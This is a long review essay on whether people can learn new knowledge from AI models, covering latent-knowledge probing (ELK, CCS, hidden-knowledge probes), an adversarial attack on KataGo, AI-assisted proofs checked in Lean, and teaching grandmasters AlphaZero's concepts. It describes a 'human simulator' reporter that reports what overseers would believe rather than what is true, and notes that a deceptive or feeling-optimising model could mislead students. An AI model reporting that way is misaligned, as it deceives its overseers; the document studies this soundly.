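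In both cases, people also needed knowledge that the model could not have given them. DeGrave and colleagues knew that the positive and negative images came from different places, and which parts of an X-ray radiologists examine. The pneumonia researchers knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that hospitals treated patients with asthma differently. Physics World reports that DeGrave and Janizek therefore recommend that clinicians help to identify possible shortcuts. This kind of checking works less well in fields that people understand poorly, because they will recognise fewer faults and may accept more of them as discoveries.

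Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spot by attacking it, not by explaining its network. After the attack succeeded, they compared the network's activations on positions with a ring and on nearly identical positions without one, and found that a few groups of activations in one layer responded very differently. The adversary could find the weakness without anyone knowing what to look for because the rules of Go determine who has won. Doctors can't search for a medical model's mistakes this way because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, varying patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical.

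People also learned something new from the model used in the attack. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Pelrine learned to exploit it from the adversary's games, without examining its network. The adversary couldn't beat an amateur, so anyone who judged it by its general strength at Go would have expected to learn nothing from it.

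## What language models hold but do not say

Learning from a language model's outputs is easier than learning from a Go program's games, because people can ask a language model questions in ordinary words. Interpretability adds to what they can learn this way only if the model holds information that its answers leave out, and if examining the model's internals recovers more of that information than better questions would.

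### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes how a model could hold information without reporting it. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI chooses a plan whose footage looks good to them.

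A plan can also look good because it interferes with the camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. People watching the footage see only a diamond on a pedestal, but the predictor has to take the photograph into account to predict that footage, so the information is somewhere in its activations.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the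 answer.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a photograph | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters are right and so have the same loss. If people mislabel a case, training favours the simulator, which reproduces their mistake. Researchers could stage hidden thefts to tell the reporters apart, much as one unusual patient would distinguish a model that detects disease from one that detects position. But they can stage and label only tricks they understand, and they need the reporter for tricks that would fool them.

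The rest of the report proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to every proposal, including richer training data and changes to training meant to favour honest reporters. They require a method to work in the worst case they can imagine, so a method that fails their test might still work on most real models.

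The vault is an easy case in one respect, because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be missing. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, and the translator would check those points to decide whether the diamond was in the vault or in a robber's bag. If a model had a scientific concept that no person shared, the concept would have no counterpart in a person's model of the world, and nobody would know what to ask the reporter.

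### Searching for truth without labels

People cannot label answers they don't know, so Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that needs no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a language model's activations for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, as logic requires.

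1. The researchers turn each question into a pair of statements, one answering it "yes" and one answering it "no".
2. They run the model on both statements and record the activations.
3. They subtract the average activations of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word was present.
4. They train a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

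L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. Because the search never uses the right answers, researchers who hope to learn new things from a model could, in principle, run it on questions that nobody can answer.

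The weakness is that many things other than truth follow the same rule. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proved that arbitrary features of a question can satisfy the loss. Suppose someone adds the word "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the rest. A probe can then satisfy the loss by giving "yes" statements a probability of 1 when the added word is "banana", and "no" statements a probability of 1 when it is "shed". The table shows p⁺ and p⁻ for two questions that both contain "banana".

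| What the probe follows | Is Paris in France? | Is Rome in Spain? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Falsehood | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The extra word | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

The loss is the same if true and false are swapped, so someone has to decide afterwards which end of the direction means "true". A few questions with known answers would be enough to decide this. They would also show that the "banana" probe doesn't track truth, but they couldn't rule out a probe for some other property that matches the truth on every question people can check.

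A real probe can find a feature only if the model's activations represent it, so the proof does not show how often CCS goes wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one with random extra words, and found settings in which the probe predicted some other prominent feature instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces this to the subtraction in the third step, which removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording. CCS then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The paper's method sorts the pairs into groups and subtracts within each group, which reduces the effect of distractions such as an extra word.

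Farquhar and colleagues expect one problem to remain after such repairs. Language models learn from text by many writers, and can represent what a particular character believes. A character's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth, even if many of them are false. A probe that finds what an educated person would believe is a human simulator in ARC's sense. It would be right wherever experts are right, but it would also repeat their mistakes on the questions where a better answer would be new knowledge.

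### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) went back to using labels in order to measure how much a model leaves out. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

The same definition works for any way of scoring answers, so researchers can use it to compare scores from a model's outputs directly with scores from its activations. If the activation-based scores rank the answers better than any output-based score, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

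The researchers tested three fairly small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. Each model gave 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model graded them. If the recorded correct answer was not among the 1,000, the researchers added it. Two of the three external scores were versions of the probability that the model would produce the answer. The third, called P(True), was the probability of the word "True" when the model was shown the answer and asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

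One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
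| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score; the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

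That 9% would not help anyone who lacked the answer, because the probe only scores answers that someone supplies, and here the researchers supplied the correct one from a database. When they used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, it was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3% for whichever of the 1,000 the model was most likely to produce. Adding the correct answer to the list raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so most of the improvement over the ordinary answer depended on someone already having the correct one.

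The comparison with asking also favours the probe somewhat, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled examples but took the external scores from the models without further training. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they could try only three. P(True) beat the other two in every test, which means that asking a model to check an answer already recovered much of what asking it to produce one had missed. Training a model on the same labelled examples to judge answers might close more of the gap, though a better probe might widen it again.

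### Knowledge relative to a way of reading it

Whether Gemma knows who made the Volvo B58 depends on how its knowledge is measured. Its output probabilities imply that it would usually answer BMW, but by the probe's measure it knows the correct answer perfectly. Gekhman and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining knowledge relative to a scoring method. The same issue arises well beyond their experiment. For example, Vafa and colleagues disagreed with Internò and colleagues about whether a network had learned gravity, partly because they used different methods to read the network.

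The idea of a model's knowledge would be meaningless if a probe could take its answers from any source. A probe that ignored the model's activations and looked up each answer in an encyclopedia would score perfectly on any model, even an untrained one. Researchers prevent this by keeping the probe simple and testing it on facts that were not in the probe's training data. Running the same probe on a randomised copy of the model, as researchers did with BERT, would be a further check.

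A new scientific claim would not be in any database, so people could use such a probe only to sort guesses. They might score 1,000 hypotheses about a disease and test the highest-scoring ones first. This would be valuable even if the probe were only somewhat better than chance, but the probe would have to read the model's best estimate of the truth rather than what most experts would accept. Researchers could check this with claims that experts rejected but that later turned out to be right, using a model whose training text ended before expert opinion changed.

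*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a web page from the open research group EleutherAI, notes that researchers who want to know what a model encodes usually ask it in some form, and that if a system knew something people didn't, they could not be sure of recovering it. So far, examining the internals of small models has recovered slightly more knowledge of obscure facts than asking them, but asking the strongest models has recovered much more than examining their internals.

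### A proof that nobody had to extract

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and Alpöge released no version for people to read. Alpöge's remark that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages circulated widely, but 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports that it was meant as a joke.

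The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in the library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted each step. Two of those programs have been proven unable to accept a false proof.

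*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six checking programs accepted the shorter version too.

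The proof gave people knowledge they lacked, but Claude produced it as text, and nobody inspected Claude's activations at any stage. Claude's reliability didn't matter, because a proof that passes these checks is correct regardless of who or what wrote it. In mathematics, a proof checker automatically supplies the outside evidence that Oh and Jin ask for.

The proof was also probably not in Claude before Claude wrote it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly. If so, Claude's parameters held an ability to make progress with guidance, and a researcher who examined the model beforehand would not have found a finished proof. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares the approach to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching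 through far more moves than a person could. If the proof also came largely from search, less of it was in the model to extract. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the atlas automatically, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Having a proof without understanding it

With the Lean proof, people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can yet explain why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people understand them. He puts this one last and expects that understanding it will take some time.

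De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, connect to what they know and use again. Mathematicians used to produce both together, since nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede were writing about OpenAI's September 2026 solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and argued that an answer without an intelligible proof does not fully solve a problem.

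A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had raised a related worry about an AI solution that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". A proof about these equations would hardly change weather forecasting, so the problem matters mainly for the mathematics that people develop while solving it. With such a solution, people would have the answer but lose a reason to develop that mathematics.

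So far, mathematicians have looked for the missing understanding in the text of the proofs. Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory. The guide is unfinished and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Understanding is further along for OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several colleagues and the model GPT-6 Astra, and now probably understands it as well as anyone does. By early November 2026 Moshkovitz had explained it in two whiteboard talks, without anyone needing to look inside the model that produced it.

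A readable account of a proof can still get it wrong. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is correct, but someone who read the written version to learn why would be studying a different argument. A saliency map that misdescribes an accurate network misleads its reader in the same way.

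Some authors may not try to understand their results. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 for this reason. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone wanted a solution. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. It also expected far more submissions than the roughly 800 STOC received in each of the previous two years, and the public list now has 1,665.

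Under the STOC call for papers, authors may still use AI, but every paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work, its context and what is new in it. The committee will judge the paper rather than the video, which mainly serves as evidence that a person understands the result. An author could probably prepare a good talk with a language model's help and still struggle with questions afterwards. But the committee has identified a real problem, since a model can produce a correct result that is then published without anyone having a justified belief in it.

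### What is left inside the model

If the result is in the text, interpretability might still recover the idea behind it. Perhaps Claude represents some short reason why the Riemann hypothesis is true and wrote it out in millions of unhelpful steps. Even then, mathematicians could ask Claude for the idea without having to trust the answer, because a good idea should make the proof shorter and Lean can check the shorter proof. The 76,000-line version suggests how much rewriting alone can shorten a proof, although a short proof can be as hard to understand as a long one.

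The proof also omits how to find such proofs, including which approaches failed and what made a step look promising. A mathematician who knew how Claude chose its steps could apply the same judgement to other problems, which might be more useful than any single theorem. People can also ask Claude about this. An August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, includes an appendix on how the result was discovered.

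But Lean cannot check a model's account of how it made a discovery. The account might describe what happened, or it might only resemble the accounts that mathematicians usually give and readers find convincing. This is the problem ARC described, except that here the model is reporting on itself. Researchers could use interpretability to test the account, for instance by finding the activations that represent a supposedly decisive idea, suppressing them, and observing whether the model still takes the same step. Checking an explanation the model has already written is easier than finding one among unlabelled features. Even if researchers confirmed the account, people might be unable to learn the ability it describes by reading about it, as Ngo suspected of Go.

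The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when the model cannot answer questions. The networks that recognise patients' race from X-rays or predict protein structures give no reasons for their outputs. Researchers could attach a language model to such a network to describe what the network detects, but they would have to train the language model on cases where people already knew what the network had detected. The language model might then learn to name whatever a radiologist would expect to see.

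## Experiments on whether people can learn what a model knows

A correct description of what a model has learned is useful only if people can understand it. Much of the hope for interpretability rests on the assumption that they can. A few researchers have tested this assumption by teaching people and measuring what they learned.

### A conjecture without an argument

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states the assumption as a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The paper distinguishes the concepts a machine uses from those people understand. Some concepts that only the machine has may be unfamiliar to people but learnable with effort or a good explanation. Others may be alien concepts, which affect the machine's behaviour but which people could never understand, however good the explanation.

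The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. In both forms, Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, concise explanations and tools such as memory aids. They write that if the conjecture is true, people could learn anything a machine learns, and interpretability might be one of the most important projects in the history of modern science.

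They say that they offer no argument for its truth, and they leave it to others to define the class of intelligences and decide how to measure "most". They come closest to giving a reason when they compare it to computing, where any universal computer can simulate any other. But simulating a machine is different from understanding it. A person with enough paper and several lifetimes could do all of a chess network's arithmetic by hand and get the same moves without learning anything about chess.

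The weak form could also be true without supporting the extraction view, because the few concepts people couldn't understand might be the whole reason a model outperforms them.

Experiments can show whether people can learn a particular concept from a particular model, but they could not easily refute the conjecture, because a defender can always say that a better explanation would have worked.

### Searching AlphaZero for concepts that people lack

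The best-known experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) wanted to find concepts in M − H, the machine's knowledge (M) minus human knowledge (H), and teach them to top players. *PNAS* published the study in 2025, and Schut's thesis, *How machine learning models encode knowledge*, presents it as the only application of the full four-stage procedure.

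A program can be superhuman because it calculates more, because it reasons about familiar ideas in a new way, or because it knows something new. Schut and colleagues set aside the first possibility and count the other two as superhuman knowledge, so a familiar idea that AlphaZero uses in an unexpected place can qualify.

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept accounts for the choice. They look for its concept vector v, a direction in the network's activations, by solving

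minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ represents the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ represents those at the same point in a rejected line. The dot product of either with v measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of those entries to zero. The optimisation problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

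Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) then (5, 2) along the chosen line and (1, 2) then (2, 4) along the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) satisfies the conditions because it gives the chosen line scores of 3 and 5 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2. The vector (0, 1) fails because it gives the rejected line higher scores. The concept would then be whatever the first activation measures. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the conditions, so a working version must require a minimum difference between the two lines' scores. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

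The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one layer, the vectors satisfied the conditions in 99% of unseen cases for concepts about which pieces were present, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Strengthening the vector for a strategic theme also helped AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network evidently uses at least some of these vectors.

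To find new concepts, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas AlphaZero learned near the end of training. The search still produced many vectors for concepts that people already know or that apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the student to match the final version's moves on examples of the concept, then tested it on other examples. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

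The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and on the same number from human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

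The novelty filter measures how AlphaZero represents the positions people reach, not what people know, because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero. An idea might be missing from those positions because opponents seldom allow it, even though every grandmaster would recognise it. Schut and colleagues also report that, in the layer they relied on most, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857. They treat this as evidence that M − H is not empty, but the difference of about 5% shows only that AlphaZero's games produce slightly more varied activations.

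### Teaching four grandmasters

The last part of the study therefore had to test whether the concepts were new to people and whether people could learn them. The participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each of the four players first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred line of play, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Counting repeated puzzles twice, three players worked through 36 puzzles and the fourth through 48. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

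| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 16 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 6 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from a different square, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and only then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on its original square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying and two of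 four afterwards.

Another concept involved valuing space over material (the total worth of a player's pieces). A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this concept, but missed it in a puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably did not learn the concept, and suggest that learning it may take more examples.

Players already knew the component ideas, such as provoking pawn moves with bishops and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs mainly in when it applies such ideas, because it never learned the rules of thumb that players absorb as beginners. For instance, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. This fits the broad definition of knowledge they started with, but it falls short of a concept that people have no words for.

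Nobody put the concepts into words during the study either. The researchers measured how each one related to labelled concepts, and found that the one in the bishop puzzle was strongly linked to gaining space, but they taught only by example. The grandmasters therefore acquired something closer to an ability than to a statement they could justify, although their comments show that they understood the reasons for many individual moves.

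### The comparisons that are missing

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, a change at least this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But each player answered several puzzles on the same concept, so the results were not independent and the evidence is weaker than the 4% figure suggests.

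The players also solved different puzzles before and after, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets may have differed in difficulty. If two players had started with one set and two with the other, higher scores on an easier set could not have been mistaken for learning.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. By the last test, the grandmasters had spent hours studying AlphaZero's solutions and knew that the right answer was often a move they would normally reject. They could have scored better by becoming more willing to pick strange moves, without learning any of the concepts. The researchers had ruled out a similar explanation for the student network by training a copy on random positions. They could have run a similar check on people by showing other grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's solutions, but to positions chosen without the concept vectors.

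That control is important for the extraction view. AlphaZero's preferred line comes from its search, and anyone can read it without examining the network's activations. Interpretability contributed the grouping of positions into concepts. If players learned as much from ungrouped positions, the improvement would be another case of people learning from what a program does, as Go players have for years.

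Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero is reasonable in chess, where the program is much stronger than they are, but it measures imitation. A player who found an equally good alternative got no credit, and in their written comments the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. A superhuman program can also be badly wrong in rare positions, as KataGo is about rings of stones in Go, and this scoring would reward a student for learning such a mistake. The study did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts months later or won more games.

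The work succeeded as a first step, which is how Schut and colleagues describe it. Some of the world's best players saw and understood ideas in AlphaZero's choices that they had missed, which is evidence against the suspicion that a superhuman program's reasons are entirely beyond human understanding. But the teachability filter had already discarded nearly all the candidates, keeping only those that another network could learn from examples, so the result gives little evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

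### Michie's criterion

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a suitable standard for these experiments by distinguishing three levels of machine learning. At the weakest level, a program's predictions improve as it sees more data. At the next, it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. At the highest, which Michie called ultra-strong, it teaches people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the training data alone.

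The last clause requires people to improve more after seeing a program's explanation than they would have by spending the same time on the raw examples. The AlphaZero study lacks this comparison.

In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested whether people could learn a concept from a program that learns short logical rules. The concept was relational, meaning it depended on how several things were connected, as "grandparent" does. Participants could not work it out from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the program's definition. Some ideas are evidently hard to discover but easy to understand once stated. The extraction view depends on trained models containing many such ideas.

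In 2021 Ai, Muggleton and colleagues ran a similar test with simple two-player games and found that a machine's explanation can also make people perform worse. They proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", meaning that its rules are simple enough for a person to learn and take less mental effort to apply than solving the problem without them would. Compared with people who taught themselves, participants did significantly better with rules inside the window and significantly worse with rules outside it, even though the rules outside it described a sound way to play.

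In these experiments, the program's knowledge was already written as rules, so nobody had to extract it from a network, and the games were simple enough for the researchers to know the right answers. The experiments therefore test the extraction view's last assumption separately from the others. Even if every earlier step succeeds, the result may be too complicated to help. A Go evaluation that really consisted of 20,000 weighted features would be far too complex to fall within the window.

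### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the player's move left a 48% chance of winning and the program's would have left 52%, the player's move was four percentage points worse.

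By this measure, players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon tradition and explore new moves.

The study is observational, so it can't show whether a professional thought of a move that is new to the record of human games or copied it from a program. Memorising a program's opening moves would raise the measured quality of play without teaching a player anything that applies to unfamiliar positions. Analysing the middle of games separately would help to distinguish the two explanations, because by then players are past anything they could have memorised.

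Professional players' training methods and competition also changed over the same years, and no comparable group went without a program, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having one. The quality of play was measured by a program, so players could score higher by imitating its style as well as by playing better. In ordinary positions, the two probably go together.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player who regularly reviews games with AI, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the study's own data are evidence that the programs have had a minimal effect on how well people play. If that is right, Go is a discouraging precedent, because strong programs with convenient displays have been freely available since 2017 to people motivated to learn from them.

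How a program presents its evaluation of a position seems to affect how well people can learn from it. Earlier Go programs showed only the probability of winning, while KataGo also estimates how many points a player is ahead. People judge Go positions by counting points, so the estimate made KataGo more useful for teaching than earlier programs, according to an article in Frank Lantz's newsletter. This improvement came from changing what the program reports, and didn't require anyone to interpret its network. Even a large, well-established gain in professional play would mainly be evidence that people can learn from a model's outputs.

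### A model that teaches

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models that, unlike a Go program, can detect when a student is confused. In agentic interpretability, a model helps a person understand it over a long conversation, tracking what the person knows and offering explanations without waiting for the right question. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" interpretability, which examines the model's internal parts.

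The proposal borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because players of that strength might be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. A model that could assess what a student already understood could find the right level for almost anyone. In one imagined example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, and would design puzzles to suit that player.

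Kim and colleagues also describe a way to talk about concepts that have no name. Researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train it to stand for a concept the model represents, such as its concept of a good answer, which may differ from a person's. People can then use the word in conversation and ask the model about it. This could help them understand some unfamiliar concepts, but it would not help with a truly alien one, because a person could use the word without grasping what it meant.

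The paper's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no experiment. Something similar has since happened with the AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, where Dana Moshkovitz's group could check the model's statements against the proof.

Often there will be nothing to check the model's explanations against, and the method depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its student, and recommend inspective methods where safety is at stake. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's activations while questioning it, then checking whether its description of the change is consistent with what the researchers did. An honest model could also teach badly. If developers train it on whether students feel they understand, it may learn to produce that feeling, and people often think they understand an explanation better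 than they do.

Measuring the results is difficult because the student's replies shape the lesson, so no two people receive the same explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for human students. Such a test would be inexpensive, but it has the same weakness as the teachability filter for AlphaZero, since people may be unable to learn a concept that one network can learn from another. Michie's criterion would apply unchanged. One group would talk to the model, another would spend the same time with the data or with the model's plain answers, and both would then attempt unseen problems.

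### Physics that nobody understands

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Krenn finds this unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and that he calls it the "dystopia of future science". He thinks it can be avoided, since other tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

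An early case came from software that Krenn first created to design tabletop experiments. Rana Adhikari's team at the California Institute of Technology used it to look for better detectors of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that merging black holes send out, according to Quanta Magazine. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* reports that the software found an improved design and that nobody understood why it worked. This problem is milder than that of an unreadable network, because the design is an explicit plan and physicists know the laws that govern its parts. They can remove one component at a time and calculate what changes.

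Rapid progress makes Krenn's worry more pressing. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. In September 2026, leading models could solve about 60% of them. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%. People understand these solutions because they found them first, but the same models can also work on problems that nobody has solved.

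Unlike Krenn, David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow thinks reproducing a result matters more than interpreting the model behind it, as he told Malone in *AI's black box problem*. In the same article, Admir Greljo of the University of Basel argues that people could check the work of a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Those checks would establish whether a result is correct, but not when it will stop holding. The British navy lost a reliable cure for scurvy because it didn't know when the cure would stop working.

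*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that some discoveries will depend on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can share with one another but cannot explain to people. These would be alien concepts in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and insisting that people understand them might only slow progress. But the paper concludes that physics still needs explicit theories that experiments could disprove, and that people need explanations to steer AI towards the kinds of discovery it has so far missed.

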